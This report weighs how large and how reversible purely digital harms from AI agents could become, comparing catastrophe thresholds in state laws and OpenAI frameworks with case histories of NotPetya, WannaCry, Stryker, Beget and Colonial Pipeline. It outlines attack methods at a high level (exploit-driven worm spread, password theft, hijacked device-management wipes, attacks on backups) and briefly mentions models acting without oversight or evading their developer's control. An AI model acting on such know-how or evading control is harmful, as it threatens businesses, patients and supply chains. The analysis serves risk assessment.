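# Worst-case scale and recoverability of purely digital harms caused by AI

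## What counts as purely digital harm, as catastrophe and as recovery

Purely digital harm is harm that a person or an AI system does only by acting on software, data, networks or financial records. Examples include deleting a company's files, emptying bank accounts, publishing stolen medical records and knocking a payment network offline. Most harm of this kind is small. It is an open question whether the worst cases could become catastrophic or leave damage that nobody can repair, or whether they would stay severe but recoverable as long as they have no physical consequences.

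How much damage purely digital harm can do affects how we should judge AI systems that can act only through a computer. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction, can write code, send messages and move money, but it cannot handle physical objects. If digital damage is limited to a low level, a model that is very good at hacking remains a manageable problem until it gains physical machines, weapons or human helpers, and a society could focus most of its safeguards on keeping it from getting them. If there is no such limit, the hacking skill is dangerous enough by itself.

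Developers already have to act on some answer to this. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest rating and one it had given no earlier model. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

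### Three layers of harm

If an intruder encrypts a hospital's patient records, the hospital loses data, income and the money it spends on repairs. These losses stay within software, data and finance. But without its records the hospital may turn ambulances away, and a patient may die on the longer drive. That death is a knock-on harm, which means injury, death or shortage that people suffer because a digital service stopped, although the attacker damaged nothing physical. If the intruder also takes over the infusion pumps and raises the doses, that is physical follow-through, a further step that damages things or people directly by commandeering machines, using weapons or directing human agents.

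The death of the patient in the ambulance counts as purely digital harm because the intruder only altered data. The death followed from the hospital's heavy dependence on that data. If such deaths were excluded, the claim that digital attacks cannot kill would be true by definition, regardless of the evidence.

To use the pumps, by contrast, the intruder must reach another set of machines, get past any safety limits the maker built in, and avoid being noticed by nurses. The size of the harm then depends on what those machines can do to a body. If that harm also counted as purely digital, the question would lose its point, because almost any modern weapon is controlled by software. Even a catastrophe caused by a pathogen would count as digital if an AI system had ordered the pathogen from a laboratory by email.

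The test is whether the attacker damaged anything physical, and it is somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases. Suppose an intruder switches off a region's electricity through the grid operator's own software. If nothing has broken and the operator can switch the power back on, deaths during the outage are knock-on harm. If the intruder's commands destroy a generator, the deaths that follow come from physical damage.

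OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, does not clearly separate digital harm from physical harm. At the lower cybersecurity rating, High, the main concern is that AI could automate existing kinds of cyberattack, increasing their volume and upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders. The word "catastrophe" first appears at the higher rating, Critical, where the examples are "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". Military and industrial systems often control physical machinery, but OpenAI's own infrastructure is an almost purely digital target. The framework leaves it unclear whether OpenAI thinks an attack could become catastrophic without any physical step.

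### How large is a catastrophe?

Legislators, companies and academics all write about catastrophic risk, and the amounts they have in mind differ enormously.

State law sets the lowest threshold for catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will help to cause, in a single incident, either the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in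 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states first set the threshold at twice as many people but the same sum of money. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, required more than 100 casualties, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used nearly the same test for what it called "critical harm".

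The change of wording may matter more for digital harm. Both final texts define property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data and software should qualify. It is less clear whether lost income does, because neither definition mentions it. In a digital incident, the sales a company loses while its systems are down may well exceed the value of anything the attacker deleted.

The statutes also set conditions beyond the dollar figure. A billion-dollar cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or was evading the control of its developer or user. An attack that does the same damage probably falls outside the definition if a criminal gang directs the model step by step.

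OpenAI's threshold is well above the states', and its financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars ...". An earlier version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same sum to define "catastrophic risk", a stronger term.

OpenAI now uses two scales. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new American and European rules, uses more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion, with a note that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that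 OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

Academic writers on global catastrophe set the bar higher still. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggested that about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would clearly qualify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) is less exact, giving as examples several million fatalities or "severe disruption to the social and political global order". A purely digital event could conceivably cause such disruption without killing anywhere near several million people.

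| Term | People | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | over $1 billion (10⁹) | AGORA |
| Catastrophic risk (New York) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | over $1 billion (10⁹) | New York State Senate |
| Severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions (10¹¹ to 10¹²) | OpenAI |
| Catastrophic risk (academic) | several million dead | no figure | Chin |
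| Global catastrophe | about 10 million dead | about $10 trillion (10¹³) | Bostrom and Ćirković |

California's $1 billion threshold and Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold differ by a factor of 10,000. An attack that destroys $50 billion of property would be 50 times the first threshold but only 0.5% of the second, so two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

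The thresholds also differ in how much financial loss they treat as equivalent to one casualty, which matters because so much digital harm is financial. Dividing each dollar threshold by the matching casualty threshold gives roughly $20 million per death or serious injury for California and $1 million per death for Bostrom and Ćirković. OpenAI's figure is something like $100 million, but it is less precise because the definition gives only "hundreds of billions" of dollars and "thousands" of people. Relative to the casualty threshold, an attack that causes only financial damage therefore has to be larger to count under OpenAI's definition than under the other two.

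### What it means to recover

People use "recovery" to mean different things. An engineer who says a bank has recovered usually means that its systems work again and its data is back. This is restoration, regardless of what the bank lost in the meantime. A customer means that she has been compensated for her losses. A historian might ask whether society returned to its earlier path, or whether people stopped trusting electronic payments and a government kept its emergency powers.

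Each kind of recovery can happen without the others. The bank can restore its ledger within a week, but by then a shop that could not pay its suppliers may be bankrupt. An insurer can pay out for a unique archive that no one will ever rebuild. An economy can return to its old rate of growth after a disaster, but the people who died cannot be brought back. Which kind of recovery a writer means matters particularly for the reversibility thesis, the claim that cyber damage is limited in scale because people can undo it faster and more cheaply than physical damage. That claim is most plausible when recovery means restoration.

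OpenAI's framework includes a test of this sort. One of its five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that either people feel it at once or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A harm that people feel at once meets this criterion even if engineers could repair everything within a month, so Astra's Critical rating does not mean OpenAI found that the damage would be permanent. Researchers have not agreed on how to treat permanence either. Chin notes that one earlier taxonomy of AI harms includes reversibility and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers whether a risk is difficult or impossible to reverse, but leaves reversibility out of the paper's own seven dimensions.

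Engineers have exact measures for restoration, at least. Suppose a firm copies its database every midnight. On Tuesday at 5 p.m. the database fails, and the staff need three days to get it running again from the copy. The recovery point is the moment to which the data goes back. Here that is the midnight before the failure, so the firm loses 17 hours of orders and must re-enter them or do without. The recovery time is the wait until the system works again, here three days.

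The firm can reduce the data loss and the three-day wait independently. Hourly copies would limit the loss to at most an hour of data, and spare servers would shorten the wait. In general, a firm that makes a copy every *T* hours risks losing up to *T* hours of data, and *T*/2 on average if failures come at random moments.

Attackers can choose their timing. If someone quietly corrupts records for six weeks before anyone notices, the last clean copy will be at least six weeks old, if the firm keeps copies that old. The three-day estimate is also for one firm on an ordinary day, when suppliers and outside specialists are free to help. It may be far too short if thousands of firms fail together.

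Recovery time matters for people as well as firms, because knock-on harm builds up during the wait. If a patient dies on Wednesday while the hospital's records are down, her death is an irreversible loss, one that no later effort or payment can undo, even if the records come back complete on Friday.

How much a backup helps depends on what the attacker did to the data. Security engineers distinguish between availability (people can use a system or its data when they need to), integrity (the data is correct and nobody has altered it without permission) and confidentiality (only authorized people can read the data).

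Backups work best against loss of availability. Ransomware is malware that encrypts data and demands payment for the key, and a working key would restore the data. A wiper destroys data or makes machines unusable, with no working way to undo it. In both cases, a clean copy lets the owner rebuild without the attacker's help. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without human help, whatever else it does. A single program can combine these traits. In 2017, NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, spread as a worm and did the damage of a wiper.

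All this assumes that the copy survives, but an intruder who controls the network may attack the backups too. The usual defence is to keep a backup that is either offline, so that an intruder in the live network cannot reach it, or immutable, so that the intruder cannot alter it.

Backups only partly repair a loss of data integrity. A clean copy can undo a false entry once someone has noticed it and worked out when the falsification began. Until then, nightly backups copy the false records along with the true ones. If the falsification goes unnoticed for six weeks, restoring the last clean copy would also erase six weeks of genuine transactions, which the firm would have to reconstruct from other evidence.

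Backups do not protect confidentiality. A stolen patient file or a published list of informants stays exposed however many copies the owner has, and each additional copy is another that could be stolen.

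## NotPetya and other destructive malware

Wipers are a hard test of backups because the attacker has no reason to make recovery possible. A ransomware gang must be able to return the data, or victims will stop paying. Victims of a wiper can recover only what they prepared for or what the attacker missed. Most of what the public knows about such attacks comes from case histories, which draw on investigators, journalists and companies' reports to shareholders. The most complete is that of NotPetya, which broke out in Ukraine on 27 June 2017.

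### How NotPetya spread

The attackers started with Intellect Service, the Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about a million businesses, or roughly 80% of those in Ukraine. According to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary's *NotPetya* (2021), a Columbia University case study, the intruders reportedly stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then gave themselves administrator rights and hid backdoors in M.E.Doc's updates. Customers installed the updates as usual, and the attackers used the backdoors to deliver NotPetya.

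Once inside a network, NotPetya had two ways to reach other machines. One was EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built around a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an outsider run any program on a vulnerable machine without a password. The agency kept the flaw to itself for five years. Microsoft, which had reportedly received a warning, released a patch for newer versions of Windows in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April. Companies running those newer versions had more than three months to install the patch before NotPetya arrived. Some older versions got a patch only after the leak, and the oldest never got one.

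Patching was not enough to protect a network, because NotPetya also used Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, had written it in 2011 to demonstrate that a Windows feature stored users' encrypted passwords together with the keys that decrypt them. If an administrator had logged in to an infected machine, NotPetya could take the administrator's password and use it to log in to other machines on the same network, so a single infected computer could bring down thousands of patched ones.

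NotPetya then encrypted the machine's data and displayed a ransom demand. In real ransomware, the criminals use the victim's identification number to find the right decryption key. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that NotPetya's number was random, so the attackers could not have used it to unlock the data, even for victims who paid.

### What it cost

Wired magazine collected the losses that the largest corporate victims reported, in a list that Zinio reproduces.

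| Company | Business | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | pharmaceuticals | $870 million |
| FedEx (through TNT Express) | deliveries | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | construction | $384 million |
| Maersk | shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelēz | snacks | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | consumer goods | $129 million |

These figures rose as the companies kept counting. When the Council on Foreign Relations reviewed the attacks of 2017, FedEx had reported only $300 million. Merck had reported $300 million for the third quarter and expected a similar amount in the fourth.

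The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. In its official statement, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June's NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018), the government cited only "billions of dollars in damage".

The White House's $10 billion estimate is hard to check from outside. The six losses in the table add up to about $2.3 billion. Cybereason, a security company, counted $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by late 2017, although the Council on Foreign Relations thought the real cost was probably much higher. If the White House was right, more than three-quarters of the damage fell outside those six companies. Some of it would have fallen on firms that published nothing, and some on customers who were never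 infected but could not get their deliveries.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative has tried to fill this gap. It can account for nearly half of the total and infers much of the rest. To estimate the damage in Russia, for example, it started from 80 companies in Russia and Ukraine that the security firm Group-IB had identified as victims. It assigned 60 of them to Ukraine and 20 to Russia because another security firm, ESET, had found that 75% of infections were in Ukraine. The Initiative could name only 10 Russian victims, and it concedes that doubling that number "may be methodologically ugly".

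Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports a second ESET figure, that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. This doesn't fit the $10 billion total, because it would leave $2 billion for the rest of the world, less than the six foreign companies lost between them. ESET was probably counting infected machines, not money.

The $10 billion figure is therefore a rough official estimate that nobody outside the government has reproduced. The uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with the thresholds in the previous section. Even if the true figure were as low as $3 billion or as high as $50 billion, the damage would exceed the $1 billion in California's law and be far less than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

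### What came back

The big companies all resumed business, but some took months. Maersk needed nearly two months to recover fully, according to Steinberg and colleagues. FedEx warned investors in July 2017 that TNT might never restore all its affected systems or recover all the business data that NotPetya had encrypted. Companies have little reason to publish what they lost permanently, so there is little public evidence of how much of the damage was irreversible.

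Merck had to stop production and borrow doses of its vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, from the US government's emergency stockpile. This prevented a shortage because the government already had finished doses in storage, where malware could not destroy them. A stockpile can cover a temporary halt in production, but it would not have helped for long if Merck had been unable to rebuild its systems.

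The attackers' aim somewhat limited the damage. The White House described NotPetya as part of a Russian effort to destabilize Ukraine, and the attackers released it through software that only companies doing business in Ukraine had much reason to install. It also looked for new machines to infect mainly on networks it had already entered, and could infect only Windows machines. A firm without a Ukrainian office or a connection to an infected partner was fairly safe.

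The attackers had little control over NotPetya once they released it. It infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two energy companies owned by the Russian state, so any attempt to confine the damage to Ukraine and the foreign firms operating there failed.

### WannaCry, Shamoon and Kyivstar

WannaCry, which broke out in May 2017, also used EternalBlue, but it searched the open internet for vulnerable machines. Steinberg and colleagues report that it spread to as many as 10,000 computers an hour and caused about $4 billion in losses. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, gave the same figure within days of the outbreak, before anyone could have added up the actual losses.

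Luck played a large part in stopping WannaCry. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program first tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infection, not knowing that the program was written to shut down if the address answered. His registration stopped most new infections within hours of the outbreak. Nobody knows how much damage WannaCry would have done without this kill switch.

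WannaCry had also shown what EternalBlue could do, and a patch was available, yet millions of systems still lacked it when NotPetya arrived six weeks later. This is evidence against expecting defenders to fix a vulnerability quickly after it has caused one disaster.

In August 2012, the Shamoon wiper hit about 30,000 workstations at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The attackers seem to have intended more damage than they caused. Abdullah al-Saadan, a company vice-president, said that December that they had wanted to stop the flow of oil and gas. Production continued because Aramco ran it on systems separate from the office network. The company said it had restored its main internal services within about two weeks.

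The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, is closer to a worst case for a single company. On 12 December 2023, about 24 million subscribers lost their connection. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside the network for months and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar restored its services in a little over a week. Until then, people who could get a SIM card from another operator could still make calls, because the attack did not affect rival networks. The disruption might have been much worse if all of Ukraine's operators had shared the same core systems.

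### Wiper attacks in 2025 and 2026

In three more recent attacks, the intruders deleted everything they could reach without needing a worm, by taking over the tools that the victims' staff used to manage their computers.

The first victim was a Ukrainian grain logistics company. The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* describes how one hacking group got in on 16 July 2025 with a malicious email attachment and later handed its access to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. On 17 September Sandworm ran a deletion program on the company's computers from a central point. ESET has not named the company or disclosed how much was lost. It thinks Sandworm attacked the grain sector and other Ukrainian industries that year to weaken the country's economy.

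#### Stryker

Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with annual sales of about $25 billion, lost tens of thousands of devices in an attack on 11 March 2026. A group called Handala, which researchers link to Iran, claimed the attack. According to an unnamed source cited in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, the hackers took over an administrator's account in Intune, a Microsoft service that companies use to manage staff laptops and phones. The source said they created a second account with even wider powers and sent the command to erase devices, an ordinary Intune feature that is useful when an employee loses a phone.

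Reports differ on how many devices the hackers wiped. Handala claimed more than 200,000, and TechRadar's source put the number at almost 80,000. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. His figure and the 80,000 may both be right, since the 80,000 includes devices other than laptops.

Stryker also changed its account, having first said that it had found no malware and that the incident was confined to its Microsoft systems. Twelve days after the attack, it wrote in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator, that the intruders had used a malicious file to hide their activity and that the disruption extended beyond the Microsoft systems. The file could not spread by itself.

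Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing were down for weeks, and it did not restore its operations until the first week of April. Its products kept working. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), its defibrillators and connected hospital beds run independently of its corporate network, and some of its hospital communication products use Linux, which this attack could not affect. Sales staff took orders by hand, but hospitals had to reschedule some surgeries that needed custom-made implants because the parts had not shipped.

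Stryker's sales grew by only 2.6% in the first quarter, compared with 10% to 12% in each quarter of the previous year. One analyst calculated that the company had missed forecasts by about $317 million. Lobo said he could not think of any business Stryker had lost, and the company kept its growth target for the year at 8% to 9.5%. In July it was still working through a "tremendous number of orders" for medical beds, according to MedTech Dive. By the end of October Stryker (2026) had cut the target to between 6.5% and 7%, down about two percentage points, or roughly $500 million in sales. The company does not blame the attack for the cut, and it also had supply problems in another part of the business. But Lobo's confidence that Stryker would recover all the missing sales within the year now looks optimistic.

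#### Beget

Beget, one of Russia's largest web hosting companies, suffered a smaller attack that did more permanent damage. During the night before 2 November 2026, intruders broke into the servers Beget uses to manage its infrastructure and launched a wiper. Beget disconnected all its servers about 25 minutes later, according to Interfax's *Beget восстановит данные на высокопроизводительных серверах только для половины пользователей*. By then the wiper had destroyed the company's cloud systems, including the virtual servers that customers rent.

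Beget had kept two kinds of backup for its virtual servers, complete images and copies of the files. All the images were lost. Antoniuk (2026), in *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget*, reported on 4 November that the file copies were intact. Two days later Beget said that it had file copies for only half of the virtual-server users and could not recover the other users' data. Those users have permanently lost their data unless they kept their own copies.

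Even the surviving copies were hard to use. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported, in *«Облачная инфраструктура уничтожена». Кибератака уничтожила облачную инфраструктуру провайдера Beget* (2026), that Beget had also lost some of the records linking accounts to the services customers had paid for, so staff had to work out which copy belonged to whom. They also had to inspect more than 1,000 servers by hand before switching them back on, in case the intruders had left something behind.

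Beget's other services did better. Servers that customers managed themselves were running again the same day, and about 60% of the ordinary web hosting was back by 6 November. Beget expected to restore all of its hosting customers' sites eventually. TecnoAndroid's *Beget, attacco wiper azzera il cloud* (2026) puts Beget's total customers at over 200,000, but only some of them rented virtual servers.

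Beget's revenue in 2025 was 1.8 billion roubles, very roughly $20 million, so even the complete loss of the company would be tiny next to NotPetya. Permanent data loss requires an attacker who can reach the backups, but the attack doesn't have to be large. At Beget, control of the management systems seems to have been enough to reach many of the backups.

### Why these cases do not set an upper limit

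None of these seven attacks, including the one on the grain company, came close to causing $100 billion in damage. This would be weak evidence that destructive malware cannot do that much damage even if the seven were a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all major destructive attacks cause more than $100 billion in damage. The chance of seeing none among seven independent attacks is (1 − *p*)⁷, which is still about 5% when *p* is 35%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the seven cases only rule out shares above about 35%. Nobody believes the share is close to that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from other evidence.

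These cases are also a poor guide to how much damage someone could do by trying to hit every country at once, because as far as anyone knows, none of these attackers was trying to do as much damage as possible worldwide. The attackers behind WannaCry demanded money. Sandworm was fighting a war against one country, and the attacks on Aramco and Stryker each targeted a single company. Nobody has claimed the attack on Beget, but it stayed within one company's systems.

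Perhaps nobody has tried to cause maximum damage with malware because those who could do it would suffer from it themselves. States have most of the skill needed for such an attack, and they also have a lot to lose. NotPetya infected Russian companies, and a more aggressive worm would have infected more of them. The risk of harming themselves is a good reason to expect such attacks to be rare as long as the skill stays with states, but it does not show that the damage would be small if somebody without that worry acquired the skill and tried.

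A determined attacker could also easily remove some of the limits in these cases. WannaCry's developers could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's developers could have let it search the whole internet for machines to infect. An intruder who waits for months, as at Kyivstar, has time to look for the backups. The variety of systems that kept Stryker's defibrillators and Ukraine's other phone networks working would be much harder to overcome, because the attacker would need a separate way into each. Any upper limit on the harm probably depends more on this variety, and on how well people can rebuild when many organisations fail together, than on the choices attackers made in these seven cases.

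## Supply chains after the Maersk, Colonial Pipeline and JBS incidents

A cyberattack on one company can stop work at others that the malware never reached. A factory may run out of parts because its shipping line has lost track of the containers, or a petrol station may run dry because a pipeline operator can't use its computers. How far the damage spreads depends partly on how long the first company takes to recover and what its customers can do in the meantime.

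### Maersk's outage

Maersk, a Danish shipping company, held about 15% of the world's container-ship capacity when the NotPetya malware got into its network on 27 June 2017. According to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), NotPetya did most of its damage within seven minutes. The ships kept sailing, but Maersk no longer knew what was in its containers or how to get them to their destinations.

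Maersk's terminals stopped first, and its chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations*, 2017). Some took longer to reopen, including Maersk's Los Angeles terminal, the largest in that port, which was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Deloitte, a consultancy that helped with the repairs, says it took nine days to restart what it calls the world's most automated terminal.

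When the computers, phones and gates failed at Maersk's terminals in New York and New Jersey, workers went back to paper, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). Other employees coordinated through WhatsApp on their own phones. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volume fell by only 20% while the company had essentially no IT, CIO Dive reported.

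Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology at the time, said that 95% of containers reached their destinations on time, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019). That is even more reassuring than the 20% fall in volume, but the two figures probably measure different things, since the fall would include cargo that Maersk never accepted. Banks also said that port authorities had let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. He thinks they agreed because Maersk had been open about the attack.

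Averages like these can hide serious trouble for particular customers. A well-known European retailer that relied on Maersk for nearly all its shipments was at risk of running out of clothes to sell.

### Rebuilding from one hard drive

A company that runs on Windows usually keeps a directory, called Active Directory, of its users and machines and what each may access. Without it, staff cannot log in to shared systems and engineers can repair very little else. Maersk's main and backup copies were all connected to the live network, and NotPetya destroyed every copy it could reach.

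One copy of Maersk's directory survived because a power cut had taken an African office offline. Crosignani and colleagues place that office in Ghana, following a book by the journalist Andy Greenberg. Banks and Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of security a year after the attack, both say it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Lagos seems more likely, because Banks organized the rescue himself. According to his account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), the local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected him and the drive. Powell said it still took nine days to recover the directory. Banks thinks the drive saved up to four weeks.

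NotPetya infected Maersk's Windows machines but could not infect its mainframes, Linux servers or main storage network. The data backups therefore survived, and Skou told investors that the company had lost no data. But the index showing what was in the backups was on an infected server. This is a circular dependency, in which the tools needed to repair a system depend on that system. The office phones were another, since they ran over the failed network.

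Banks decided to rebuild the Windows machines from scratch. He said Microsoft had found a way to break the encryption, but it worked on only one device at a time. His team of 2,000 was far too small for the rebuild, so Maersk brought in about 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM and borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had missed. No shop had enough USB sticks to carry the new software to every office.

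Snabe told the World Economic Forum that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. That is hard to reconcile with Powell's figure of nine days for the directory alone, unless most of the other work happened at the same time. Other accounts give much longer recovery times, mainly because they define recovery more strictly.

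| Time after the attack | What Maersk had recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | most servers, PCs and applications reinstalled | ITPro |
| about 2 weeks | business "back to normal" | Los Angeles Times |
| 5 weeks | core IT rebuilt, including more than 60,000 laptops | Deloitte |
| nearly 2 months | full recovery | Steinberg and colleagues |
| 3 months | whole business fully online | Infosecurity Magazine |

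For Maersk's customers, the first two weeks mattered most, since cargo was moving fairly normally after that.

The size of Maersk's loss is also uncertain. Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) projected that the attack would cost the company $200 million to $300 million. Skou narrowed this to $250 million to $300 million in Maersk's *Annual Magazine 2017/18*. Banks has since given higher figures. In 2019 he said Maersk lost $350 million in revenue, and in 2025 he said the attack and recovery cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The official figure covers the effect on profit and may leave out new equipment that Maersk counted as investment. It deserves more weight than a conference talk eight years later because the company gave it to shareholders. But if Banks is right about both sums, the total cost was over $1 billion.

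### Colonial Pipeline and JBS

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a line of roughly 5,500 miles that supplies petrol, diesel and jet fuel to the US East Coast. A criminal gang had locked the company's IT systems with ransomware, but Colonial itself decided to stop the fuel. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that he had feared far worse consequences because the company knew so little as the attack unfolded, according to Fortune (2021).

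His reasoning makes sense if the intruders could have reached the equipment that controls the pipeline. Pumping fuel while an intruder controlled that equipment could have caused physical damage, so Colonial shut the pipeline down rather than risk a disaster. The interruption in fuel supply was still a purely digital harm, since the pipe was ready for use as soon as the company trusted its systems again.

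Colonial had backups, but its CEO, Blount, said it would still have taken days to work out the extent of the damage, according to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*. A backup gives a company clean data, but it does not show where an intruder has been. Colonial also had no plan for ransomware, although it spent an average of $40 million a year on cybersecurity. It paid a $4.4 million ransom in the hope of restoring its systems sooner, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the money (Fortune, 2021).

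The Colonial pipeline was down for six days. Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response* says the attack affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many petrol stations ran out. KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack* describes the shortages as widespread in the Southeast, while Business Insurance's *Cyber defenses compromised ahead of hack Colonial CEO* calls them "localized". Both descriptions fit a shortage that was bad in one region and mild in most others.

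It is hard to know how much of the shortage came from panic buying, but some simple arithmetic shows that it could have made the difference. Suppose petrol stations start with enough fuel for *S* days of normal sales. During the outage they receive a fraction *f* of their normal deliveries, and drivers buy *d* times as much as usual. The stock then lasts

*S* / (*d* − *f*) days,

as long as drivers buy more than the stations receive. Take a stock of five days, which is only an illustration, and let deliveries fall to 55% of normal. If drivers buy as usual, the fuel lasts 5 / (1 − 0.55), or about 11 days, well beyond the six-day shutdown. If they buy twice as much, it lasts 5 / (2 − 0.55), or about three and a half days, and the stations run dry before the pipeline restarts. An area that got nearly all its fuel from Colonial would have run out sooner in either case.

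Panic buying of petrol is limited because most drivers cannot store more fuel once their tanks are full. Much of the missing petrol had only moved from the stations' tanks to the cars' tanks. The region therefore had more fuel than the queues suggested, although drivers who arrived late with empty tanks could still be left without any.

A few weeks later, ransomware hit JBS, a global beef processor. Like Colonial, JBS stopped operations for several days, and both stoppages caused "protracted supply chain bottlenecks", according to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021).

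Delays can outlast the stoppage because a plant that normally runs close to full capacity has little room to catch up. If it loses three days of production and can then work 10% faster than usual, it needs 30 days to clear the backlog. A plant that can work 50% faster needs only six. Cattle are also harder to store than petrol, since a farmer has to keep feeding animals that the plant cannot take.

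### Losses among the customers of NotPetya's victims

Cases like these cannot show how much customers lose in total, because a company can have a bad year for many reasons. Crosignani and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of NotPetya. They identified eight listed companies that the malware had infected, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx, and used a database of business relationships to find 233 of their customers.

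They compared each customer of an infected company with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from one. In their example, two American companies make medical equipment. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, a rival that NotPetya missed. If the first company's profits fall relative to the second's after June 2017, the disruption at Maersk is the likely reason. The estimate is the change in the customers' profits minus the change in the comparison firms' profits over the same period. The two groups' profits had followed similar trends before the attack, which makes it more plausible that the attack caused the later difference.

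The customers' operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The median firm in the sample earned about 5% on its assets, so the drop was roughly a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

Crosignani and colleagues estimated that customers of the eight infected companies lost $7.3 billion, about four times the $1.8 billion in losses that the companies themselves reported. Both figures are from the July 2021 revision of their paper, and a journal version followed in 2023.

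The fourfold figure is much less reliable than the finding that customers lost money. One can reproduce the $7.3 billion from the study's summary tables by taking 1.3% of the customers' combined annual profits of about $560 billion. But the statistical estimate was a fall of 1.3 percentage points of *assets*. The customers' assets total about $9 trillion, so the loss would be nearly $120 billion.

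A loss of $120 billion is not believable either, as it would be about 12 times the White House's estimate of all the damage NotPetya did. The figure is probably too high because the statistical method gives each company about the same weight, while a few very large companies own most of the assets. If smaller customers lost a large share of their profits and the largest were barely affected, the average effect could be right and still be almost useless for estimating the total in dollars.

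It is probably a coincidence that the $1.8 billion and the $7.3 billion add up to $9.1 billion, close to the White House's $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues left out every firm in Ukraine and Russia, where NotPetya did much of its damage, along with unlisted companies, hospitals and government agencies.

#### Which customers suffered

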